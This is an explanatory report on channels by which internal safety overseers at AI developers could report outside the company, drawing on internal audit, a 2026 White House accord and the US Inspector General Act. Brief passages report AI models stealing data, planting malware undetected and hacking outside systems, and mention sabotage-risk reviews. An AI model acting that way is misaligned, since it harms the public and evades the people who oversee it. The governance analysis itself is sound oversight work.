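# How internal safety overseers at AI developers can report concerns outside the company

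## Why an internal safety overseer needs a way to report outside the company

An internal overseer is a person or team inside an organisation whose job is to check its conduct and controls, not to run them. The most familiar kind is an internal audit team, which is independent of management, tests the organisation's controls and reports to its board of directors. Internal audit dates from the 1930s, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

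A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An overseer in such a company might check whether its tests detect dangerous abilities, whether its defences against theft work, and whether managers follow its published safety policy. Six companies have promised in a voluntary White House accord to form, by 31 December 2026, internal teams to monitor model safety, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so whom such a team may talk to is now a practical question.

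### How the role differs from similar ones

Large companies often divide risk management according to the Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies to AI. Some teams build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. Others, such as security or compliance, advise and challenge them. Internal audit has no operational role and tells the board how far to trust the other teams' reports. For example, if the chief risk officer tells the directors that a model poses little risk, the head of internal audit may tell them that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

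A safety researcher at the same company studies how a model misbehaves or builds a safeguard against it, while the overseer checks whether the safeguard works and whether managers acted on the research. People move between the two jobs because few others have the technical knowledge. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who check controls they recently helped design lose some independence unless there is a cooling-off period in between.

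A whistleblower learns of wrongdoing and takes it outside the usual chain of command, typically once and at personal risk. An overseer reports as a regular part of the job. The advantage of reporting every quarter is that sending a report does not accuse anyone. The two roles overlap in law. Senate Bill 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and most overseers at a frontier developer would fit that description. Schuett also proposes that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit. An engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens dismissal for speaking up, could go to internal auditors who do not answer to that lead, and the details would stay inside the company.

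Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. They are more distant from the developer than an internal overseer is, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a list of detailed assumptions rather than on the underlying sensitive evidence. Apollo read the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI limited how much it could read and for how long. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They also consider internal audit too close to the company to give credible assurance on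 its own.

### What the overseer knows and whom it depends on

Insiders know the most relative to outsiders before a model is released. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them, and that those systems may be well ahead of anything public in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined how companies govern this internal use and acknowledged a significant gap in what outsiders know about it. Failures can also stay hidden. Fortune (2026) discussed two incidents in which AI models stole data and planted malware without anyone detecting it at the time, and observed that developers themselves evaluate the safety of their models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know.

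So the overseer may be the only person with both the knowledge and the duty to raise a problem. But the company pays the overseer's salary and can dismiss them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how this worked at OpenAI in October 2024. The chief executive, after consulting the board, chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and decided which cases to send upwards. Its members had no protection against removal. The board therefore relied on a group the chief executive had picked to provide the information it needed to keep the chief executive in check. Dismissal is a real risk for people who work on safety. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026, citing a "breach of trust",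 while they accused it of putting corporate interests above safety.

The usual remedy in corporate governance is to have the overseer report to the board instead of management. This helps because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so an independent source keeps them better informed. Schuett's case for internal audit rests largely on this point. But the board is still part of the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with them, but within days he was back and a new board was being put in place. Caputo concludes that board-level independence alone is not enough. An overseer who can report only to the board has no other recourse if the directors side with management, or if they object and lose. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways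 to influence an internal audit team that is formally independent.

Hiring outside auditors fills part of the gap, but an internal overseer still needs a way to report outside the company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an audit at the most basic of their four levels would take from several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. Its conclusions may start to mislead within days or weeks as the systems change. Auditors also have to find out whether the company has withheld anything, and the paper lists protected whistleblowing channels for employees among the safeguards that can help them do so.

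A way to report outside the company could also make staff less candid with the overseer. Much of what an overseer learns comes from colleagues who explain in interviews how their team gets round a rule when a deadline is close. Schuett notes that staff may resist auditors who could find flaws in their work, especially if they are personally liable for mistakes, and a line to a regulator gives them more to fear. If they stop talking, the overseer and everyone who relies on it will know less. This objection is much weaker against a channel that limits what leaves the company and removes details the outside reader does not need than against one that passes everything on. Setting those limits requires some account of which information is dangerous and to whom.

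### Which information is dangerous to spread

Information is sensitive if its spread could cause harm. A company can call nearly anything an overseer reads sensitive, so it helps to ask who would be harmed if the information got out. Whoever would be harmed has a fair claim to have it withheld, and that is often someone other than the company.

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model outside the company's monitoring and remove its safety training with a little more training, and nobody can recall the copy. Acharya and Delaney treat unreleased systems as a prime target for sophisticated attackers, including states. Theft would harm both the company and the public, so the company's claim to secrecy is strongest for the weights. This claim is also the easiest to respect,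 because an overseer can report that too many contractors could download the weights without including them in the report.

The value of training methods, proprietary data and in-house tools is mainly commercial, since a rival who learned them would save time and computing power. The public also has some interest in keeping them secret, because a better method can spread to less careful developers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information. Trade-secret law supports the company's claim to secrecy against competitors and the press, but the claim is much weaker against a regulator that must itself keep the secret. The company can also abuse the claim, because it usually decides what counts as a secret and benefits from defining the term broadly.

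The public would bear the harm if attack methods or biological details became known. These include a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, a software flaw that a model has discovered, a description of the company's own defences, or a model's answer to a question about making a pathogen. The claim to secrecy therefore belongs to the public, and a company or government can exercise it only on the public's behalf. How long the claim lasts depends on the information. A software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix, whereas instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. But these details are sometimes the evidence an overseer needs to report. Nobody can judge whether a model gave real help with a weapon without reading what it wrote, so at least one outside reader needs the expertise and security to do so.

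An overseer sees personal and customer data in records of conversations with a model, incident files and staff interviews. Disclosing this data could expose a user's private life, a client's business plans or an employee who spoke frankly about a superior. The claim to confidentiality belongs to them, often with the backing of privacy law, and the company only holds the data on their behalf. A report can usually leave out names. Where a name matters, as when one manager overruled the same warning three times, the overseer can give it only to the person who has to act on it.

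Legally privileged advice is confidential communication between a company and its lawyers when the company seeks legal advice. If it spreads, an opponent may be able to use it in court, and managers may become less candid with counsel. The privilege belongs to the company, and an overseer who gives the advice to an outsider without authority may put the privilege at risk. In US law, however, the privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. A manager who tells a lawyer that a safeguard failed does not make the failure itself privileged. A company that runs every incident review through its legal department can still make it hard to tell what is privileged, and it is awkward if the same department decides the question.

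Being embarrassing does not put information in any of these groups. When developers publish the safety documents that Senate Bill 53 requires, they may redact them to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to protect their reputation. Yet even board minutes and internal governance papers, which Gomez and colleagues place among the least dangerous material a company holds, can hurt its reputation.

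### Four questions to ask of any reporting channel

A reporting channel is the set of rules on who may tell what to whom, in what form and by when. How any such channel works depends on who receives the report, who decides what is withheld, what the overseer may see, and who can remove the overseer.

An outside recipient is a body outside the organisation that receives a report, such as a legislature, a regulator or an attorney general. There can be several recipients, and they can receive different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers share information about the capabilities and test results of internal systems with relevant government agencies and with staff who hold a clearance.

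If a developer can withhold information from a report, it can remove the report's substance while the reporting channel stays formally open. Senate Bill 53 lets the developer make its own redactions, but requires it to describe and justify them in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the full text for five years. The developer still decides what to redact, despite its interest in the outcome, but a later investigator can check those decisions against the full text.

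An overseer can report only what it is allowed to see. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access, but Gomez and colleagues explain why a frontier developer might hesitate to grant it. They sort company information into four types: organisation charts and policies; procedures and system documentation; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as weights and logs. The security risk rises in roughly that order, but an auditor confined to the safer types can confirm only that a rule exists and makes sense, not that anyone follows it. In their example, Boeing's 737 MAX, audits of actual practice found systematic failures to follow documented procedures. They recommend graded access, isolated workrooms and monitored, time-limited sessions instead of all-or-nothing access. Brundage and colleagues would have outside auditors draw an adverse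 inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

The formal safeguard against removal is for-cause protection, a rule that an office-holder can be dismissed only for stated kinds of misconduct or failure. Caputo recommends protection against removal for AI safety teams, along with board approval of appointments and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. The fund matters because a company can keep an overseer in the job but take away their staff.

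The main comparison on all four questions is the US inspector general, the head of an independent audit and investigation office inside a government agency. Since 1978, inspectors general have worked under dual reporting, which means that an overseer answers both to the head of the organisation and to an outside recipient, in their case Congress. Caputo's own model is the independent agency, such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. But inspectors general, unlike the Federal Reserve, work inside the body they have to resist, and some work in intelligence and defence agencies where careless disclosure could get people killed. Their disputes with agency heads and presidents over records, secrecy and dismissal also have a long public history, which AI developers do not yet have. The analogy is weakest for the outside recipient,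 because Congress writes the laws that govern an agency and controls its budget, while no outside body has comparable power over a private AI company.

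## Internal safety teams at AI developers that report to the board

In most of the plans developers and researchers have proposed, internal overseers report no further than the board of directors. An overseer checks the company's safety measures and tells a committee of directors what is wrong, and the directors make the managers fix it. The arrangement comes from internal audit, which other industries have used for decades but which has little track record in AI safety.

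### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it covers any check an organisation carries out on itself, including a developer's own tests of a new model. In corporate governance, it means only a permanent team that is independent of management and usually reports to the board through its audit committee. The head of the team is often called the chief audit executive. A developer can employ many people to test models and still have no internal audit in the stricter sense if no such team checks whether the tests are any good and whether managers act on the results.

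The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model addresses a common problem in large companies, where legal, compliance and security teams all handle risk and may duplicate some tasks while missing others. The first line is the teams that make the product, the second is the teams that advise and challenge them, and the third is internal audit, which checks both. At a frontier developer, researchers who train a model need access to its weights, and a security team might set the rules for that access and watch for breaches. Internal audit would test whether the monitoring can detect unauthorised copying of the weights, and whether researchers have obtained unrecorded exemptions from the rules.

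Outside auditors and public supervisors are separate from this internal structure. In Schuett's account of the model, they are more independent than internal audit and provide additional assurance.

Most listed companies have adopted this structure, and it is especially common in finance. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance, and one that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. This evidence only partly applies to AI. The associations may exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Auditors who test a control against fraud also know what a failure looks like, whereas researchers are still working out how to tell whether an AI model is dangerous.

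### The case for internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett begins with five difficulties in governing frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. A developer cannot easily stop a released model from causing harm, models can spread fast, and the risks are hard to estimate. Developers also do not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. Internal audit most directly addresses this last difficulty. An auditor who had no part in the testing or engineering could discover, and tell the directors, that the testing team used an early version of the model or that the safety policy relies on a safeguard that engineers have since switched off. Internal audit cannot make a model's abilities easier to predict.

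One of the three limits Schuett concedes is that auditors take up engineers' time and may delay a release. This matters to a company racing its competitors, and it also gives managers a respectable reason to restrict the auditors, since they can complain about delay without disputing any of the findings.

Senior management can also capture the team without ordering anyone to change a report. An auditor who hopes to move into a research job has reason to stay on good terms with the head of research, and a team that depends on executives for its budget may learn which subjects to avoid. Schuett cites several studies of how internal auditors struggle to become or remain independent of senior managers. Schuett also reviews research on computer audits, which found that audit quality depends on both the auditors' technical competence and good relations with the people they audit. Good relations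 help auditors learn what is going on but also make it harder to write a damaging report, which may help explain why the problem persists.

Internal audit also works only if the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. An auditor who knows little about machine learning may confirm that the testing team filled in every form but miss that the test measures the wrong thing. Schuett concludes that internal audit might not be sufficient, but that developers should not skip "this obvious first step".

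### What the auditors would check, and how often

Schuett argues that developers need internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues describe how developers might organise it. In their method, the chief audit executive bases the audit plan on an assessment of the company's largest risks, instead of auditing each department in turn, and the board approves the plan. Board approval matters because the easiest way to avoid a bad finding is to leave the subject out of the plan, and a chief executive who wants to do that has to persuade the directors.

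Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels and rate each on its cost, the friction it causes when a company releases a model, and how fast its conclusions go out of date.

| Level | What the auditors check | How fast findings age | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether filters stop harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
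| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, who can override a safety decision and how warnings travel upwards | Slowly | Low | Low |

Audits of the model examine the source of the danger directly, but they need specialists, who are scarce, and their findings go out of date as users discover new ways around the safeguards. They also may not be feasible for unreleased models that change from week to week, and they don't protect against theft of the weights. Audits of the surrounding systems cover theft, and ordinary computer auditors already have most of the skills needed. Governance audits are the cheapest because decision rules seldom change and the methods are well established.

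Gomez and colleagues give governance a low friction rating because they are measuring the burden on technical systems, and a review of who approved a release puts little burden on them. But such a review examines the conduct of executives. If an auditor finds that the chief executive overrode a safety committee, the report will cause more trouble inside the company than any finding about a faulty filter, and an overseer may need to take it beyond the board.

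At the end of 2025, almost nobody outside the developers was doing this work either. METR and Apollo Research tested particular models, the security company Irregular assessed models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers held standard information security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework.

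Audits can take place annually, half-yearly, quarterly or continuously through automated checks, with special reviews when something happens. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major models appear roughly every 110 days and that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, about three major models would be released between annual audits. They therefore recommend different frequencies for different subjects; for example, a company might test its filters at every release and its release procedure once a year.

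### Who does the work and what they may see

A developer can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm to do everything, or appoint an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Staff auditors keep secrets within the company but raise more doubts about independence. An outside firm is more independent, but using one means that more people outside the company handle the developer's secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because the chief audit executive can examine the most sensitive material personally and give the specialists only what they need for a particular test. The person who knows most is then an employee whom the company can dismiss, while the outside specialists, who are better protected, know less.

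Access involves the same trade-off between assurance and security, since the logs, code and test results most useful to auditors are also the riskiest to share. Gomez and colleagues suggest safeguards such as isolated workrooms and limits on how much an auditor can retrieve at once. The security team would probably run the workrooms, even though its own defences are among the first things the auditors would want to test. If that team can also refuse or delay access, it can influence the audit of its own work. The audit committee could settle disputes over access, provided that it hears about them before the audit is over.

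The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that accompanies the EU AI Act, and many frontier developers have committed to it. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its eighth commitment requires a developer to assign and document responsibility for assessing whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. Systemic risk here means the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The results must go to the management body or an equivalent such as the board. The developer may choose whether employees or outsiders make the assessment. The commitment therefore ensures that an overseer's assessment reaches the company's leadership. Developers' duties to report serious incidents to governments are separate.

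### The White House accord

In the United States, six companies have agreed to something similar, though no law requires it. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company leaders who signed as Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

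The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and fills one page, with a second for the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
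- An internal team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The committee is the most useful part for an overseer. It hears about the same control from the engineers who run it, the internal team and an outside auditor, so managers are no longer its only source. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would have their boards "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

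The internal team's job is less clear. "Ensuring" that problems get fixed could mean checking other people's fixes, which is internal audit. It could also mean making the fixes, in which case the team will later have to judge its own work, which the Three Lines Model exists to prevent. A company could also satisfy the wording by renaming an existing safety team that answers to the chief executive.

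Published accounts of the agreement's text mention no recipient for reports outside the company. Every report in the four layers goes to the board committee, although the declared purpose is to give confidence to customers and the public as well as the companies. The accounts also don't mention any right for the internal team to see particular records, systems or people. They say companies must "empower" the team, but a manager who refused it a set of logs could argue that it already had enough power. They describe no protection for team members from dismissal and no rule on who appoints them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White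 House had announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. According to Stan, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The teams will exist for up to a month before they have agreed standards to check against, and possibly before any committee has met. The external auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five commitments requires a company to send the task force a report.

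An outside recipient for the internal teams' reports could still emerge. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Such a committee could receive the reports if the companies agreed to it or Congress required it. The accord's text says that it may in time make sense to turn the four layers into law. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

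Trump also gave a practical reason for leaving oversight to the companies, telling reporters that models are "very complex" and very hard for somebody from outside to examine. That is largely true, and it is a good argument for having a competent internal team. It also supports letting that team speak to someone outside, because the team has already examined the models.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic arranged oversight

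OpenAI had an internal team and a board with power over it well before the accord, and Caputo describes how they worked together in October 2024. The Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biology. It reported to the Safety Advisory Group and could quickly alert the group's chair if it found something alarming. The group could recommend precautions, and it decided whether to send the case to the company's leaders and the board, so a warning could get lost at that stage. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could veto their choice or order a different one.

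The board thus made the final decision, but only on cases that reached it. If the Preparedness Team thought a risk was serious and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The chief executive picked the group's members, and they changed every year, which left little time to build up knowledge of earlier disputes. OpenAI had recently added an independent safety and security committee to its board. Caputo expected the committee to improve monitoring at board level, but the chief executive still picked the advisory group's members.

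Caputo accepts that the proposed protections for these teams would have drawbacks. Decisions would take longer, and money spent on safety could not go towards the benefits of AI. American law has also been moving away from the independent agencies that Caputo takes as a model. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule protecting the head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. Caputo responds that the case for independence is stronger in a company than in government. A president and an agency both serve the public, at least in principle, whereas a company's executives also pursue profit, so the people who look after the public's interest need more insulation from the executives.

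Anthropic addressed the problem at the top of the company by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose power grows over time until it can determine the company's direction. The trust may make the board less dependent on investors, but it does not by itself ensure that a warning from a junior researcher reaches the board. Caputo recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also create protected teams at lower levels. Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, Alphabet. Under the accord, the committee that hears about Google DeepMind's models would presumably consist of Alphabet directors, who also have to oversee its search, advertising and many other businesses.

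Caputo's description is now out of date. OpenAI was then planning to become a more conventional company, and in October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. By signing the accord, OpenAI has since committed to having an internal team and an independent committee that receives the team's reports directly. If OpenAI carries this out as written, the Safety Advisory Group or its successor will no longer be able to stop a finding from reaching the directors. The accord does not address the other weakness Caputo identified, that the chief executive can choose the members of such a group and nothing prevents their removal.

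Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that it matters whether safety staff can reach the directors. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day the leaders signed the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then took place without the appropriate security checks. The warnings reached management, and a protected line to the board would have given the staff who raised them another place to take them. Whether that would have changed the outcome depends on what the directors already knew and would have been willing to do.

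### Whether reporting to the board is enough

There is a good case for reporting concerns only to the board. Directors can act within days to dismiss the chief executive, halt a release or pay for better security, and few outside bodies have any of these powers over an AI company. Directors can also see all of the company's information, so an overseer does not have to remove secrets from a report to them or worry about a leak from a government office. A written warning also puts pressure on directors, because shareholders may sue them for ignoring clear signs of trouble. Most findings do not need an outside report. If access records are incomplete or a test ran on the wrong version of a model, a board committee can have the fault corrected, and a report to a regulator would add delay and ill feeling.

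OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI's board was better placed than most to resist its chief executive, because it belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity and did not have to put investors first. Yet when it voted to remove Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman soon returned. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its employees or money from its investors, and both groups preferred Altman.

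Caputo draws on the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive. Tallarita argues that no internal team will last unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Later events at OpenAI fit that prediction. The new directors seemed to Caputo less worried about catastrophic harm. By October 2024, almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left and their teams had largely disbanded. An overseer who had spent 2023 winning the old board's confidence would have lost that support when the directors left.

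The crisis shows that a board's formal power can fail when the chief executive has the support of staff and investors, and an overseer is most likely to need the board's help in that kind of conflict. But one case cannot show that boards always lose, and this one did not test how a board fares when it acts on an overseer's report. The directors complained of Altman's lack of candour but had no published audit finding to cite, and staff who saw only a sudden dismissal had little reason to side with them. A board with a documented warning from its own auditors, supported by an outside firm, might have kept more of the company behind it. The accord's committees could in principle have that kind of evidence.

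Even a strong and well-informed board decides on behalf of the company. Suppose an internal team reports that a new model has a small chance of helping someone attack a power grid, and that another three months of work would reduce it. The directors may read the report carefully and still release the model because a rival is about to release its own. They have then done what a board should do under the accord, except ensure that the company fixes the problem, and they can say that the remaining risk is acceptable. But most of the people who would lose their electricity have no connection with the company. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Pascal's remedy is legal liability and regulation. Caputo also considers outside regulation necessary, even if developers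 adopt every protection in the proposal, yet under the proposal the protected teams can report only to the board.

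## The Inspector General Act: reporting to the agency head and to Congress

Whether an inspector general (IG) can answer to both an agency head and Congress depends largely on procedural details, such as who forwards a letter and how many days they have.

### Why Congress wanted to hear from the overseers

The idea came out of a scandal at the Department of Agriculture over the dealings of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman. Several of the department's audit and investigation units had looked into parts of the affair over nearly ten years, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Statutory Offices of Inspector General (Leadership and Resources)* (1981). But the units hardly communicated with each other, and the department took no effective action until a newspaper exposed Estes. In 1962 the secretary of agriculture put the units under a single inspector general. Because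 the secretary had set up the office voluntarily, a later secretary was able to abolish it in 1974. Executives at AI developers are now forming internal teams voluntarily too, and later executives could close them.

Investigators at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare were worse off. In the mid-1970s its programmes cost more than $118 billion a year, while its central investigation unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog. They needed permission from the secretary or undersecretary to open a case. Most of the department's fraud staff reported to the managers whose programmes they were investigating, and those managers could dismiss them. Congress created an inspector general for the department by law in 1976, then examined other agencies. It found that officials had ordered investigators to drop a case and that managers often ignored auditors' recommendations. No agency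 had a formal procedure for telling Congress about serious problems, so a secretary who received a damaging report could withhold it from Congress.

Congress responded with the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, which put inspectors general in twelve more agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA. The House passed it by 388 votes to 6 and the Senate without dissent. All twelve agencies had opposed the bill, although most agreed that having an inspector general was a good idea and objected only to the version the bill proposed.

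### The objection to an official with two masters

The Department of Justice's *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), a legal opinion on an early version of the bill, states the objection most fully. Under that version, inspectors general would have sent their reports directly to Congress without executive branch clearance. The department argued that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including what it tells Congress, and that an official with "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to both branches would violate the separation of powers. The opinion called such an official "neither fish nor fowl", nominally under the agency head but free to see everything in the agency and report it elsewhere.

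The department also objected on practical grounds that some details of an investigation have to stay secret, even from Congress, and that a duty to report every flagrant abuse within seven days could ruin an open criminal case. It wanted the agency head to make all reports and control what they contained.

The Act gave the department half of this, since the main reports go through the agency head but the head does not control their contents. The head supervises the inspector general only generally and may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, with a few exceptions for national security and law enforcement. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998) explains that the Act also forbids agencies to give inspectors general programmes to run, because they could not then audit those programmes impartially. An inspector general can recommend a fix but cannot carry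 it out, a limit that the White House accord does not clearly set for its internal teams.

### How a semiannual report reaches Congress

The current rules begin at section 401 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The IG must give the agency head a written report twice a year, by 30 April for the six months ending 31 March and by 31 October for the six months ending 30 September. The head then has 30 days to send the report to the relevant committees of Congress, and another 60 days to make copies available to the public.

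Suppose an IG discovers on 1 October that a government laboratory has lost track of some dangerous samples. If everyone takes all the time the law allows, the committees can read about it on 30 May, eight months later, and the public at the end of July.

The report must describe significant problems and list earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. It must also describe any attempt to interfere with the IG's independence, such as a budget cut meant to limit the office's work or a long delay in handing over records. This makes it harder for an agency to obstruct the IG quietly. The IG must also describe closed audits that the office never published, so that congressional committees know they exist and can ask to see them.

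The agency head sends Congress the IG's report along with a separate one. The separate report contains any comments from the head and figures on what the agency has done about past audits. The head must explain why any of that work is unfinished, except for audits on which the agency reached a decision within the past year. The head can use the comments to dispute the IG's findings, but the statute gives the head no power to edit the IG's text. Kaiser and Duffy describe the duty as sending it on "unaltered".

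### Seven-day letters and other fast routes

The law provides a faster process for emergencies, which can't wait eight months. When an IG becomes aware of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the IG must immediately report it to the agency head, who must send the report to the relevant committees within seven calendar days, again with any comments. Officials call this report a seven-day letter. The statute does not define "serious or flagrant", so the IG has to judge which problems qualify. Complaints from intelligence staff about urgent concerns follow a similar seven-day route.

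Because the letter goes to the agency head first, the head has a week to fix the problem and can tell Congress about the fix when forwarding the letter. The head also gets a week's warning of the criticism.

Some reports now bypass the agency head. The table combines the reporting routes in the U.S. Code with a later amendment on refusals to provide information. CustomsMobile's *Amendments Not Shown in Text* reproduces that amendment.

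| What the IG reports | Who sends it, and to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the past six months | IG to agency head, then head to committees | About a month for the IG, 30 days for the head |
| A particularly serious or flagrant problem | IG to agency head, then head to committees | Immediately for the IG, seven days for the head |
| A recommendation for corrective action | IG to agency head and committees | On the IG's website within three days of the final version reaching the head |
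| Refused information still missing 30 days after the IG told the head | IG to committees | None stated after the 30 days |
| A suspected federal crime | IG to the attorney general | "Expeditiously" |

Inspectors general also testify at hearings and talk to congressional staff. The Act requires them to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" through their reports "and otherwise", which Kaiser and Duffy read as covering these less formal contacts.

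### The EPA letter of 2019

In May 2017 Deborah Swackhamer, who chaired the EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors, testified before a House committee. The EPA's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, had obtained her embargoed testimony in advance and emailed her about it. Members of Congress asked the agency's inspector general to investigate whether senior officials had tried to interfere. Charles Sheehan, then the acting inspector general, recounts in *Despite Requirements of Inspector General Act, Chief of Staff Refuses to Provide* (2019) that the resulting audit did not begin until August 2019. The auditors mainly wanted to know how Jackson had got the testimony.

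Investigators from the same office wanted to talk to Jackson about a different matter. He had ended an interview with them in July before they had finished. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Seven Day Letter* (2019) describes what happened next:

- On 3 October Jackson refused to tell the auditors who had given him the testimony.
- On 9 October he told the investigators that he would not meet them again unless they revealed the subject beforehand.
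- On 15 and 16 October the IG's staff asked Jackson's superiors, including the EPA administrator, Andrew Wheeler, to make him cooperate. Sheehan pressed the case in person on 18 October.
- On 21 October Jackson offered the investigators written answers to written questions. He told the auditors that he would not "point fingers" and added, "Welcome to Washington."
- On 24 October Sheehan sent Wheeler the full letter in draft and gave the agency until 28 October to produce Jackson's cooperation. Nobody replied.
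- On 29 October Sheehan signed the letter and sent it.

Wheeler forwarded the letter to the committees on 5 November, the last day the law allowed. That day he also telephoned Sheehan and offered a second interview with Jackson, and his officials asked Sheehan to pause or withdraw the letter. Sheehan refused. In his comments to lawmakers, Wheeler called the refusal "troubling", according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA fights agency watchdog accusations chief of staff stonewalled investigations*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reply of Acting EPA Inspector General to General Counsel Memorandum* (2019) says that the Act gives an IG no authority to stop the seven-day clock. An agency head therefore cannot keep a letter from Congress by promising at the last minute to cooperate.

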